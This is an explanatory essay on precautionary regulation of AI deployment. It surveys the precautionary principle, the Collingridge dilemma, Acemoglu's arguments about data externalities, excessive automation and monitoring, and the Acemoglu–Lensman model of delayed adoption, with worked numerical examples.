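# Precautionary regulation of AI and the risk of socio-economic catastrophe from unregulated deployment

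## What is precautionary regulation, and what would a socio-economic catastrophe be?

Precautionary regulation restricts or slows an activity before anyone has proved that it does serious harm. Governments already regulate medicines, pesticides and food additives this way, and some economists and lawyers want them to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that AI applications, once firms and public bodies have adopted them across an economy, could damage work, markets, politics and public knowledge in ways that would be hard to undo.

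In his 2021 essay *Harms of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argues that if AI stays on its current path and remains unregulated, it may weaken competition, privacy and consumer choice, push down wages and increase inequality, and damage the political discourse on which democracy depends. It may also produce excessive automation, which is profitable for the firm but leaves society worse off because the firm ignores the losses to workers. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Acemoglu attributes the problem mainly to how leading firms approach data and its use, rather than to the technology itself. Better rules could therefore, in principle, avoid these harms.

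From this he derives a "precautionary regulatory principle", under which regulators should slow the use of AI in advance in areas where its harms would be politically or socially hard to redress later. The principle applies to rollout (also called deployment), which means putting AI applications into use, rather than to their development. For example, a laboratory could continue training stronger models while a regulator kept existing ones out of courtrooms.

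### Rules before and after the harm

Ex ante rules apply before a product comes into use, while ex post rules, including liability, apply after harm has appeared. If a bank wanted a program to decide on loans, an ex ante rule would require it to test the program for bias before using it on customers. Under an ex post rule, the bank could start using the program at once, and a customer wrongly refused a loan could sue. The choice also affects who bears the burden of proof. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of European Union policy, consumers must in most cases prove that a product already on the market is dangerous, with exceptions for medicines, pesticides and food additives.

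Two features of a harm make the ex post route work badly. The first is externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. A job seeker who has an AI tool send out five hundred applications in an evening gains a little, but leaves recruiters and every other applicant worse off. No single victim loses enough to go to court. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) sees the same problem at the scale of whole societies, where organisations that build AI systems do not bear the costs of diffuse harms and so have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards.

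The other is irreversibility, which means that once people know of the harm, they cannot go back to the old way of doing things, or can do so only at prohibitive cost. A translation agency that replaces its staff with software may find after five years that the software makes costly errors in contracts. By then the translators have changed trades and nobody has trained successors, so awarding damages to a client would not restore the profession.

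The term "unregulated" also needs care, because no AI application operates outside the law. An American employer whose screening program rejects women more often than men can face a claim under the same civil rights statute that covers a human recruiter. Competitors who use a shared pricing program to fix prices can break competition law. Consumer law covers a shop whose chatbot misstates the refund policy, and product law covers a defective car whether a person or software was driving.

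"Unregulated" can also mean that a country has no rules written specifically for AI, which is no longer true of the European Union. The sense that matters most for Acemoglu's argument is narrower, that no rule makes the firm take account of the particular harm at issue. For example, a company can lawfully lay off two hundred clerks and install software that does their work no better. In this sense, a government can regulate AI heavily for some harms and leave it unregulated for others. Kolt makes roughly this complaint about the EU's AI Act, which he describes as aimed mainly at immediate risks and less at broader and longer-term ones.

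### The precautionary principle from Rio to Brussels

The idea that a regulator may act on incomplete evidence comes from environmental law. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) finds a precursor in West German policy of the mid-1970s. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

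This rule is mild, because a government can comply with it and still decline to act for a reason other than lack of proof, such as the cost of the measure. Scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 wrote a stricter version. Their declaration does not require the threatened damage to be serious or irreversible, does not mention cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

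The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is closer to a procedure. The EU treaty prescribed the principle for the environment but never defined it, and the Commission wanted to prevent its use as disguised protectionism. Under its guidelines, officials start with a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible. Precaution comes into play only if they have identified a potential danger and the science cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Politicians then judge whether society should accept the risk, and doing nothing is among the permitted answers. If they do act, the Commission sets six conditions on the measure:

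- it is proportional to the level of protection they have chosen;
- it does not discriminate between comparable cases;
- it is consistent with similar measures already in force;
- it rests on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting;
- it stays open to review as new data arrive;
- it can assign someone the job of producing the missing evidence.

The Commission rejects the search for zero risk. It considers a total ban disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others.

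Both the Commission and the Wingspread group had health and the environment in mind. Their formulations do not mention wages, market structure or elections, so applying the principle to the socio-economic effects of AI extends it. In a health case, the Commission can put health first because European case law gives its protection precedence over economic considerations. That ranking does not help when the feared harm is itself economic. The livelihoods that a slower rollout would protect and the income it would forgo are both economic interests, so someone has to weigh one against the other.

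The precautionary principle has so many formulations that calling it "the" principle is slightly misleading. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most of them combine uncertainty, harm and precautionary action, but in very different ways. The legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted them into four versions. The table lists these from weakest to strongest and illustrates each with a program that screens job applicants.

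| Version | Rule | Applied to the screening program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty about a risk of substantial harm does not bar regulation. | A regulator may set rules although studies of the program's effects disagree. |
| Margin of safety | Activity stays below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. | If trouble starts when the program decides half of all applications alone, the legal cap is well under half. |
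| Best available technology | Anyone running an uncertain but potentially substantial risk must use the best available technology, unless proponents show that there is no appreciable risk. | Employers must use the most reliable program on the market, unless they can show that a lesser one is safe. |
| Prohibition | The activity may not go ahead unless proponents show that there is no appreciable risk. | No employer may use the program until its maker has shown this. |

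The largest step is the first, because non-preclusion permits a rule whereas each of the other versions demands one. The margin of safety also requires something like a dose, which a toxicologist can usually measure but a labour economist often cannot. Sunstein adds that the versions differ in two ways, the degree of uncertainty that triggers a response and the tool the regulator then uses, so there could equally be a precautionary principle of disclosure or of economic incentives. He would match the tool to the evidence, using further research where the evidence of harm is weak, public disclosure where it is somewhat stronger, and controls where it is stronger still.

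Sunstein regards the weak versions as a truism and the strong ones as paralysing. Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, also rejects the strong versions because he thinks they would reduce social welfare. But he accepts that regulators should give weight to society's aversion to large harms and to the value of getting more information before allowing a risky activity.

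Acemoglu's proposal does not exactly match any of the four. It goes further than non-preclusion by recommending action, but the action is to slow use in certain areas, not to impose a general ban. The trigger is that the harm would be difficult to remedy afterwards. His later work also gives information a central place. Gans (2024) describes a model by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman with a "precautionary motive" for delay, in which society waits to become more confident that adoption will not do harm. On this point Acemoglu, an economist who wants a precautionary principle, is not very far from a lawyer who rejects the strong versions.

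### The dilemma of control

Waiting for information about a technology can make it harder to control, a problem the British technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

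The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology gets harder to control as people and institutions adjust to it and groups form with an interest in keeping it. Once a school district has signed a long contract for marking software, let its examiners go and redesigned its tests to suit the program, it will resist a ban that it would have accepted easily three years before.

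The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026) reproduces in part, describes a similar problem called the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

The severity of the dilemma depends on how people learn about an application's harms. Lab learning means discovering harms through testing and study, without wide use. Learning by doing means discovering them through real-world use, so wider use reveals more. A regulator can delay an application's rollout and lose little if a few months of lab learning would reveal its harms. But if only learning by doing would reveal them, slowing the rollout also slows their discovery.

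Collingridge thought people could keep some control over a technology by making decisions they can correct later and by keeping several technical options open, since a system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large ones. A hospital could follow this advice by keeping a second supplier of diagnostic software and enough radiologists who can still read a scan unaided.

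The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, presents a similar thought experiment in *The PP and innovation*. A regulator with today's scientific knowledge must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. Global warming might look like sufficient reason to refuse, but refusal would also have kept humanity from escaping general scarcity. The OECD suggests avoiding an all-or-nothing choice by permitting the engine with periodic reviews of its effects, or by running small pilots first. This is sensible as far as it goes, but the example assumes knowledge that Collingridge would say is normally missing at the start, and a pilot of a few years around 1800 would have shown nothing about the climate.

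### When a socio-economic harm counts as a catastrophe

The phrase "serious or irreversible damage" does not specify how bad a harm must be. Here, a socio-economic catastrophe means very large, widespread and hard-to-reverse damage to livelihoods, markets or political institutions, whether or not it directly kills people. Some AI statutes instead define catastrophic risk by numbers of deaths or dollars of damage. Four tests help to distinguish such a catastrophe from an ordinary, if painful, loss. All are matters of degree, so deciding where to draw the line takes judgement.

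- **Size.** How much income, employment or institutional capacity does society lose? For a political institution the question is whether it still does its job, for example whether elections can still remove a government.
- **Spread.** Does the damage stay in one trade or region, or does it reach many at once? Systemic risk, the risk that failures spread or coincide across a whole system such as finance, belongs here. Usage varies: the law firm Wiggin, in its summary of the International AI Safety Report, lists effects on the labour market and wider society as systemic risks in general.
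- **Speed relative to adjustment.** An occupation that shrinks over forty years can do so largely through retirement and the choices of school-leavers. The same loss over four years puts people in mid-career out of work together.
- **Irreversibility.** Can society get back to something like its former state, and at what cost?

The Great Depression clearly meets the first three tests. Between 1929 and 1933, American output fell by roughly a quarter and unemployment rose from about 3 percent to about 25 percent. The damage affected farming and manufacturing, caused some 9,000 banks to fail, and spread to other countries through trade and the gold standard. The collapse took under four years, far less time than workers needed to move into other industries, which were also cutting jobs.

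The Depression's damage was only partly irreversible. American output returned to its 1929 level by about 1936, but unemployment was still near 15 percent in 1940 on the standard historical series. In Germany, the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932. Historians disagree about how much of that rise the slump explains, but no economic recovery could reverse what followed. A test that required permanent economic damage would exclude the Depression, which seems wrong. Damage should count as irreversible enough if recovery takes a decade or comes after the loss of a democracy.

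The 2008 crisis is harder to classify, because the same shock can be a catastrophe in one country and a severe recession in another. It spread quickly from housing to banks to world trade, but American output fell by only about 4 percent and unemployment peaked at 10 percent. Greek output eventually fell by about a quarter, which is much stronger grounds for calling the crisis there a catastrophe.

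Nassim Taleb and colleagues set an even higher threshold. According to the OECD's *The PP as a regulatory approach*, they limit the precautionary principle to cases of potential "ruin" and leave everything else to ordinary risk management. If ruin means a loss from which there is no recovery, the American Depression was not ruin, so even a socio-economic catastrophe might not trigger the principle.

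Acemoglu argues that AI could cause serious harm, but he does not claim that the harm would be catastrophic. He writes that there is "no conclusive evidence suggesting that these costs are imminent or substantial". Lower wages, less privacy and a coarser political debate could all occur without losses close to those of the 1930s. Anyone who expects these harms to lead to a catastrophe needs a further argument, for instance that AI would displace workers faster than other employers could hire them, or that damage to democracy would disable the elections that might otherwise correct it.

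Whether a harm would be catastrophic does not settle whether precaution is justified. A moderate but permanent harm might justify a delay if little would be lost by waiting, but a catastrophe would not justify one if slower rollout would do nothing to prevent it.

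## Why might an unregulated market roll out AI in harmful ways?

Firms roll out an AI application when they expect it to pay. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu argues that some applications pay the firm and still leave society worse off. Firms can gather data that exposes people who never agreed to share any, use it to soften competition, and manipulate customers. They can also automate work for very small savings, let human judgment decay, and monitor workers more than is useful. (He models political harms as well, but those work differently.)

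The essay appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, and Acemoglu presented these mechanisms as theoretical possibilities. He and a co-author have since tested one of them, excessive automation, on nearly four decades of American data. For several of the others, he offers only models and examples, which can show that a harm is possible but not how common it is.

### How one person's data exposes another

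People resemble one another, so data about one person also reveals something about others. An app with data on the salaries and rents of a hundred nurses in a town can estimate those of a nurse who has never installed it fairly well. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this externality lowers the price of data. When other people's records already reveal someone's information, that person has less reason to protect their own data, so people share too much.

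A case with two users shows the mechanism. A platform wants to estimate something about each of them, such as how much they would pay for insurance. Call this the user's type. Types have a variance of 1, and a user's record shows the type plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1. The correlation between the two types is 0.8. The platform's information about a user is the amount by which a record reduces the variance of its estimate. If only user 1 sells a record, the platform learns:

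- about user 1: 1² / (1 + 1) = 0.5
- about user 2: 0.8² / (1 + 1) = 0.32

The platform values each unit of information at 1. User 1 values privacy at 0.5 per unit, so will sell for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. User 2 values privacy at 3 per unit, more than the platform would pay.

| | Calculation | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 0.5 + 0.32 − 0.25 | +0.57 |
| User 1 | 0.25 − 0.25 | 0 |
| User 2 | −3 × 0.32 | −0.96 |
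| Total | | −0.39 |

User 2 took no part in the sale and receives nothing. If the two types were unrelated, the same sale would have raised total welfare by 0.25. With these privacy values, the change in total welfare is 0.25 minus the square of the correlation, so the sale lowers total welfare once the correlation passes 0.5.

The example also shows how prices fall as the platform collects more data. Before user 1 sells, user 2 would ask 1.5 for a record. After that sale, user 2's record would reveal only about 0.28 more, and the asking price would drop to about 0.83. If the platform already held records from a very large number of equally similar people, user 2 would ask only about 0.10, because there would be little privacy left to protect, even though user 2 cares about it as much as before.

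This makes evidence on the price of data hard to interpret. In the survey experiment *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025), 67 percent of participants were willing to sell their data from the social network X to university researchers. Nearly 64 percent of those who saw a marketplace accepted prices within the suggested range, which for some participants was $0.25 to $1. People might accept so little because they do not mind sharing, or because they assume others already know most of the information. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and participants were promised that sensitive data would be removed first, so it does not test the externality.

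If user 2 valued privacy at less than about 1.78, the sale would raise total welfare even though user 2 went unpaid. In slides published by the Bank for International Settlements, Acemoglu (2021) acknowledges that most of the industry and most academics think pooling data is hugely beneficial and losing privacy does little harm to most people. He disagrees, but the two-user model cannot settle the matter because the value of privacy is an input to it.

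*The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) models a firm that passes a customer's record to a second seller. The seller then revises its beliefs about similar customers, enough in some cases to charge them a different price. The first firm has no reason to take this cost into account.

However, banning data sharing is not obviously the answer. The literature review in *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (2024) cites models in which a ban hurts users, for instance when the platforms offer complementary products, such as a calendar app and a travel app. Acemoglu and his co-authors find that closing a data market improves welfare in certain circumstances, but they also propose a scheme in which an intermediary handles the sharing.

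### Using data on competitors and customers

A firm that knows its customers well can charge each of them close to the most they would pay. In his VoxEU column, Acemoglu adds that this can weaken competition. Suppose one of two gyms has software that detects which members are about to leave, and it offers a discount only to them. The other gym's advertised price cuts no longer attract many of these people, so it has less reason to keep prices low and raises them for its own members.

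If both gyms had good data, prices might instead fall, because each could send personal offers to the other's members. The argument is therefore strongest where one firm has much better data than its rivals, which is true of only some markets.

Manipulation goes further, because the firm uses what it knows to sell people things they would not want on reflection. Acemoglu notes that this does not usually happen in models with fully rational consumers. It becomes likely when people do not realise how much a firm can predict about them. Suppose a gadget costs $12 to make and deliver but is worth only $10 to a buyer, so no price would benefit both buyer and seller. Late at night after a bad day, the buyer would pay $20, and a retailer whose software recognises such moments sells it for $18. The retailer makes $6, the buyer loses $8, and the economy has used $12 of resources to produce something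 worth $10.

Official statistics would count that sale as output. Acemoglu (2024) makes a similar point about jobs in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*: some of the new tasks AI creates, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may have negative social value.

His real-world examples are suggestive but fairly weak. The American retailer Target predicted which customers were pregnant and sent them concealed advertisements for baby products. Other companies have estimated people's "prime vulnerability moments" and advertised impulse purchases at those times. These cases show that firms predict behaviour and act on the predictions, but not how many buyers regretted the purchase, which the argument depends on. Many pregnant women presumably wanted baby products.

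### Automation that saves the firm little

A firm decides whether to automate a job by comparing the cost of a machine with the wage. For society, the relevant cost of labour is what the worker could produce elsewhere, which may be lower. Some jobs pay more than the worker could earn in their next-best job because of union bargaining, licensing rules, or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated. Economists call the difference a rent, which excludes extra pay for scarce skills or for unpleasant and dangerous work.

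Suppose a clerk earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, and software can do the same work for $25 an hour. The firm saves $2 an hour by switching, and the clerk, after finding another job, earns $7 less. Society is $5 an hour worse off, because it spends $25 on software to release labour worth $20. The table shows what happens at other prices.

| Cost of software per hour | Firm saves | Clerk loses | Net effect |
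|---|---|---|---|
| $26 | $1 | $7 | −$6 |
| $25 | $2 | $7 | −$5 |
| $20 | $7 | $7 | 0 |
| $10 | $17 | $7 | +$10 |

Software does the most harm when it is only slightly cheaper than the clerk it replaces. The clerk loses the same $7 whatever the software costs, so the net effect depends on how much the firm saves. A large saving from very good software can pay for lower prices or new hiring, but mediocre software displaces the clerk and saves almost nothing. Automation is excessive, in that the worker loses more than the firm saves, whenever the machine costs less than the worker's current wage but more than their next-best wage.

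Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. Their reasoning was that if firms automate the jobs with the highest rents first, groups of workers exposed to automation should lose their best-paid positions. They checked this in two ways:

- They compared wages within detailed demographic groups. The losses from automation were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of each group, which fits a loss of high-rent jobs.
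- They measured rents more directly, using pay differences between industries and occupations, the wages people lost after being displaced, and quit rates (workers seldom leave a job that pays unusually well). Exposed groups moved towards lower-rent jobs faster than others did.

The jobs that automation eliminated had paid, on average, about 35 percent more than the workers' opportunity cost, a premium that economists call a rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent over the whole period, but that firms' targeting of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain. They attribute 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups to automation, and about a fifth of that share to lost rents.

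This is substantial evidence that the mechanism operates, though it comes from one of its main proponents and some of it depends on his model. The model treats rents as fixed and assumes that firms choose how many people to employ at a given wage. If firms and workers instead bargained efficiently over both pay and jobs, employment would be at its efficient level and the inefficiency would disappear. Even on these estimates, automation left productivity 0.3 to 1.3 percent higher and consumption about 0.5 to 2 percent higher, so the inefficiency offset most of the gain from automation but did not make the country poorer.

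The data also end before generative AI and mainly reflect technologies such as industrial robots and office software. In written testimony to a United States Senate committee, Acemoglu (2023) cites research on early AI that found workplaces with tasks AI could automate were among the leading adopters and reduced hiring over the same period. This finding is consistent with automation but does not show that the automation was excessive.

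Better AI should weaken this argument. If software does the clerk's work for $2 an hour, the net effect in the table is strongly positive, although the clerk still loses $7. The theory of excessive automation therefore applies mainly to technology that saves little. Anyone who fears mass displacement by highly capable AI needs a different argument, about how quickly displaced people can find other work.

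### Judgment and monitoring

Acemoglu is concerned about human judgment because doing one task often makes people better at another. A junior lawyer who reads hundreds of contracts learns which clauses cause trouble and later uses that knowledge in negotiations. If the law firm gives contract review to software, it sees the savings immediately but ends up with weaker negotiators years later.

A law firm that foresaw the loss of training would keep some contract review for its junior lawyers. The market fails only if a firm overlooks this loss or escapes it, for example because the lawyers have moved to other firms by the time their lack of training matters. Each firm then relies on others to train junior lawyers, and if all of them automate the same work, no firm provides the training.

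A firm can profit from AI monitoring even when it leaves society worse off. For example, a warehouse might pay its staff $3 an hour more than they could earn elsewhere, because supervisors cannot watch everyone and people work harder in a job they would hate to lose. If an AI camera system costing $1 per worker-hour made the extra pay unnecessary, the warehouse would gain $2 an hour per worker, each worker would lose $3, and output would not change. The $1 difference, spent on the cameras, would be a net loss to society. If the cameras also reduced the losses from injuries or theft by more than $1 per worker-hour, the investment would be worthwhile for society.

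Acemoglu told the Senate committee that AI surveillance harms workers and does not generate much productivity growth. He is more confident about productivity than warranted by his citations, which are a book he wrote with Simon Johnson and a history of American manufacturing that ends in 1932.

### Why more competition may not help

Acemoglu thinks that more competition, the usual remedy for bad corporate behaviour, is insufficient here because a larger number of technology companies might all have the same business model. Customers have no reason to switch companies over harms that fall on outsiders. In the two-user example, a second platform would give user 1 another buyer, but user 2's information would leak whichever platform bought user 1's record. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not correct the low price of data and may reduce welfare further. Similarly,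 a retailer that declined to exploit late-night shoppers would lose those sales to one that exploited them.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a case in which competition causes the harm. Laid-off workers spend less, so every firm in the sector loses some sales. The firm that made the layoffs keeps all the savings but bears only its share of the lost sales.

They illustrate this with AI that costs 30 percent of the wage. With a wage of 100, each automated job saves 70. Workers spend half their income on the sector's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their pay from other sources. Each layoff therefore removes 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35 in sales. Suppose also that the cost of fitting AI to a task rises steadily, from 0 for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until the next task would no longer pay:

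| Firms in the sector | Lost sales per layoff that the firm itself bears | Share of jobs automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35% |
| 2 | 17.5 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 66.5% |
| Very many | close to 0 | close to 70% |

The owners as a group would make the most profit if firms stopped automating at 35 percent. But each firm earns more by automating further, whatever the others do, so they all continue even though every firm in the model can see exactly what will happen. In the clerk's case, by contrast, the employer would automate too much even without competitors.

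The result depends on how owners spend their extra profit. In the basic model, they spend none of it on the sector's products, so cutting wages reduces demand for those products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and several others, and report that the gap narrows in some cases but does not close. They do not estimate how large the effect is in any actual industry. The result would also be a poor reason to welcome monopolies, which have well-known harms that the model leaves out.

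Acemoglu testified that a competitive AI market with many small providers is "not a panacea", but would at least prevent a few companies from controlling the tools and the data. Otherwise, those few companies would take a disproportionate share of the profits and have more influence over the direction of the technology.

### Demand for harmful uses and the direction of research

Research tends to go into products that sell. In the clerk's case, the software leaves $2 an hour for the firm and the developer to share, although it destroys $5 of value. Suppose another tool would create $4 of value an hour by helping clerks solve difficult cases, but $3 of that would go to customers and the clerks, leaving $1 for the firm and the developer. An investor would fund the first tool, which would improve by the next year while the second remained undeveloped.

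Acemoglu therefore wants policy to redirect research from automation and data harvesting towards tools that give workers and citizens new abilities. He uses history to argue that this is possible. Automation was rapid in the decades after the Second World War, but new technologies also created many new tasks for people, and wages grew quickly. He argues that since about 1980 firms have used digital technology mostly for automation.

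He concedes that nobody knows for certain why. Computers may have been better suited to automation than to other uses. He thinks an excessive focus on automation is more likely, because countries with different institutions have used computers differently and because productivity gains have been disappointing. The international comparison is more persuasive, since productivity can disappoint for many other reasons.

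### The case for trusting markets

Innovation has beneficial externalities too. A hospital that works out how to use diagnostic software well cannot stop other hospitals from copying it, so it receives only part of the value it creates. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that markets usually provide too little incentive to innovate, and that overly strong rules on AI would make this worse and reduce experimentation. They also stress that regulating a new and fast-changing technology is very difficult.

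Markets can correct some of the harms above without a regulator. A warehouse whose cameras drive workers away has more trouble recruiting, and a law firm whose associates negotiate badly loses clients. Useful tools also appear without anyone steering research towards them. Acemoglu himself cites several studies in which generative AI considerably increased workers' productivity when firms used it to provide information or speed up routine parts of a job.

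These arguments hold up well for applications whose harms also hurt the firm. They barely apply to user 2, who has no contract to cancel. Both sides could also be right about the same economy, which might have too little AI in hospitals and too much in targeted advertising. That would be a reason to set rules for particular uses rather than take one view of AI as a whole.

### Can governments choose the direction of research in advance?

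Even if markets choose badly, governments might not choose better. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) studies this with a model of two competing technologies, A and B, each of which suits some industries better than the other. Either might be harmful, and in the basic model people find out only by using it.

For example, suppose each successful round of research adds 10 to a technology's value, and the harm, if any, is 15. A harmful technology is then not worth using after one successful round (10 − 15 = −5) but is worth using after two (20 − 15 = 5).

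Suppose only A succeeds in the first round. Scientists then crowd into A for the commercial returns. Gans finds that too many move, because a scientist who leaves B reduces B's chances by more than they improve A's, and has no reason to take that into account. So far this supports Acemoglu.

Then A turns out to be harmful. It seems obvious that a government should move researchers to B, but this depends on the probability that B is harmful as well. Another success for A would be worth 5. A first success for B would be worth 10 minus its expected harm:

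- If B has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, the expected harm is 3 and B is worth 7, so B should get more of the researchers.
- If the chance is 40 percent, the expected harm is 6 and B is worth only 4, so A should get more of them.

The dividing line is one in three. Gans calls the second case "doubling down", because the best response to a harmful technology is to improve it until its benefits exceed the harm. To steer research correctly, a government would need a fairly accurate idea of the dangers of a technology that nobody has used yet. Private investors don't know the dangers either, and in the model they ignore the harm completely.

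Gans also compares ways of intervening and finds that a ban on research does worst, because firms keep using the existing harmful version while nobody is allowed to improve it. A ban on use does better, a tax on harmful use does at least as well as a ban on use, and liability for actual harm does at least as well as the tax. Liability has the advantage of making firms consider possible harm before anyone has proved it.

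Part of that advantage comes from assuming that regulators can tax or ban a technology only once they know it is harmful, on the grounds that earlier action would be politically difficult. When Gans drops this restriction, which rules out precaution, he finds that a charge equal to the expected harm can, under certain conditions, produce the best outcome for both use and research without any need to direct scientists. He also notes that if one technology has proved safe, blocking an untested alternative may be worthwhile when the possible harm is large or likely enough.

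The ranking also assumes that courts can identify the harm and make someone pay for it, although Gans caps the payment at what the technology earns. He admits that this assumption is optimistic, and it seems very optimistic for user 2's loss of privacy or the disappearance of a profession's skills. The model's main results also hold only for moderate harm. If the harm in the example exceeded 20, the technology would not be worth using even after two successful rounds, and Gans accepts that this strengthens the case for bans. His analysis is therefore a stronger objection to steering research away from ordinary harms than to precaution against a catastrophe.

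Firms in the model can also switch between A and B in any period at no cost. Gans's own historical examples suggest that the ease of switching varies. Governments moved industry away from leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants once the harms were clear. Switching was harder with nuclear power. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and probably better safety prospects, but light-water reactors took the lead through a military programme rather than an unregulated market. The programme used them to power submarines, and private companies built on that work. Other designs fell behind, and light-water reactors were nearly everywhere by the time safety concerns stopped new construction.

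## When does the risk of irreversible harm justify slow adoption?

In Gans's model, firms can drop a harmful technology at no cost. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the opposite case, in which some industries that adopt a technology can never give it up. Their model is the main formal argument for slowing the rollout of AI. It can justify delays of decades, but only for very large harms, and the length of the delay depends on numbers nobody knows.

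### The value of waiting

Suppose a school authority can give every pupil an AI tutor. The tutor has an 80 percent chance of working, which would be worth $10 million, and a 20 percent chance of damaging pupils' learning, which would cost $30 million because the schools could not go back to teaching without it. Waiting a year would reveal which is true but would reduce the benefit to $9 million.

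- Adopt now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $2 million
- Wait, then adopt only if the tutor works: 0.8 × 9 = $7.2 million

Adopting now is better than never adopting, but waiting is better still. Economists call the extra $5.2 million the option value of waiting. It comes from irreversibility and from what is learned in the meantime, not from a dislike of risk, since the calculation weighs a dollar lost and a dollar gained equally. If the schools could undo a bad decision for $3 million, adopting now would be worth $7.4 million, and the authority should go ahead. If nobody learned anything during the year, waiting would only delay the decision without reducing its risk.

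The authority could also try the tutor in ten schools first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies this reasoning to companies buying AI, treats a pilot as a way to get information at a limited cost while keeping the option to withdraw. A pilot keeps that option open only if politicians would be willing to cancel it.

### How the model works

Acemoglu and Lensman apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Their examples include disinformation that harms democracy, mass unemployment, and cyberattacks that disrupt production.

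After a disaster, every sector that uses the new technology causes damage each year in proportion to the technology's capability. Some sectors can avoid this by returning to the old technology, but others cannot. For example, secondary schools might be unable to withdraw language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each quiet year makes it less likely. A sector should adopt the new technology once this year's gain exceeds this year's expected loss from getting stuck with it. Acemoglu and Lensman rearrange this condition into a damage threshold, L. Sectors that would do less damage than L should adopt, and the rest should wait:

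L = α + (ρ − gN) × [(α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − gO)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| ρ | Discount rate, the yearly rate at which future income loses value | 4% |
| gO, gN | Yearly growth in the quality of the old and new technologies | 2% and 2.6% |
| q | The new technology's lead, as a logarithm; e^(−q) is the old quality divided by the new | 0 at the start |
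| μ | Current probability that a disaster will ever come | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which a disaster arrives, if one is coming | 5% |
| η | Probability that a sector using the technology cannot switch back | 50% |

The first fraction in the square brackets divides the technology's current advantage by the chance of getting stuck in the coming year. The second fraction subtracts the old technology's output, which a stuck sector loses permanently. Multiplying by (ρ − gN) converts the result from a lump sum into a yearly amount.

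In year 20, for example, if a sector's old technology produces 100 a year, the new one produces 112.7, a gain of 12.7. The chance of getting stuck that year is 0.084 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.2 percent. The old output, which grows at 2 percent, has a present value of 100 / (0.04 − 0.02) = 5,000.

If the damage equaled the sector's output, it would cancel everything the new technology produces, so getting stuck would cost 5,000. The expected loss would then be 10.5, and the sector should adopt. If the damage were twice the output, getting stuck would cost about 13,050 and the expected loss would be 27.5, so the sector should wait.

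Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damages range evenly from one to five times a sector's output. This gives the following path if no disaster occurs:

| Year | Probability of disaster | Lead of the new technology | L | Share of sectors that should adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0.30 | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 6% | 0.59 | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 13% | 1.13 | 3% |
| 30 | 5% | 20% | 2.16 | 29% |
| 40 | 3% | 27% | 4.10 | 78% |

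No sector should adopt before about year 18, and the last should adopt around year 43. The slow start partly reflects the assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one in year 0. If it were already twice as productive in year 0, about 26 percent of sectors should adopt it immediately.

### How much depends on the inputs

Changing one input at a time produces very different advice for year 20:

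| Change | Share of sectors that should adopt by year 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Discount rate of 6% instead of 4% | 27% |
| Initial probability of disaster of 5% instead of 20% | 68% |
| One sector in ten cannot switch back, instead of half | 78% |

The inputs are weakly supported. Acemoglu and Lensman took the growth advantage from a McKinsey forecast. They set the probability of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, to include lesser harms as well. They offer no evidence for the 50 percent chance of getting stuck, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about the parameters in general.

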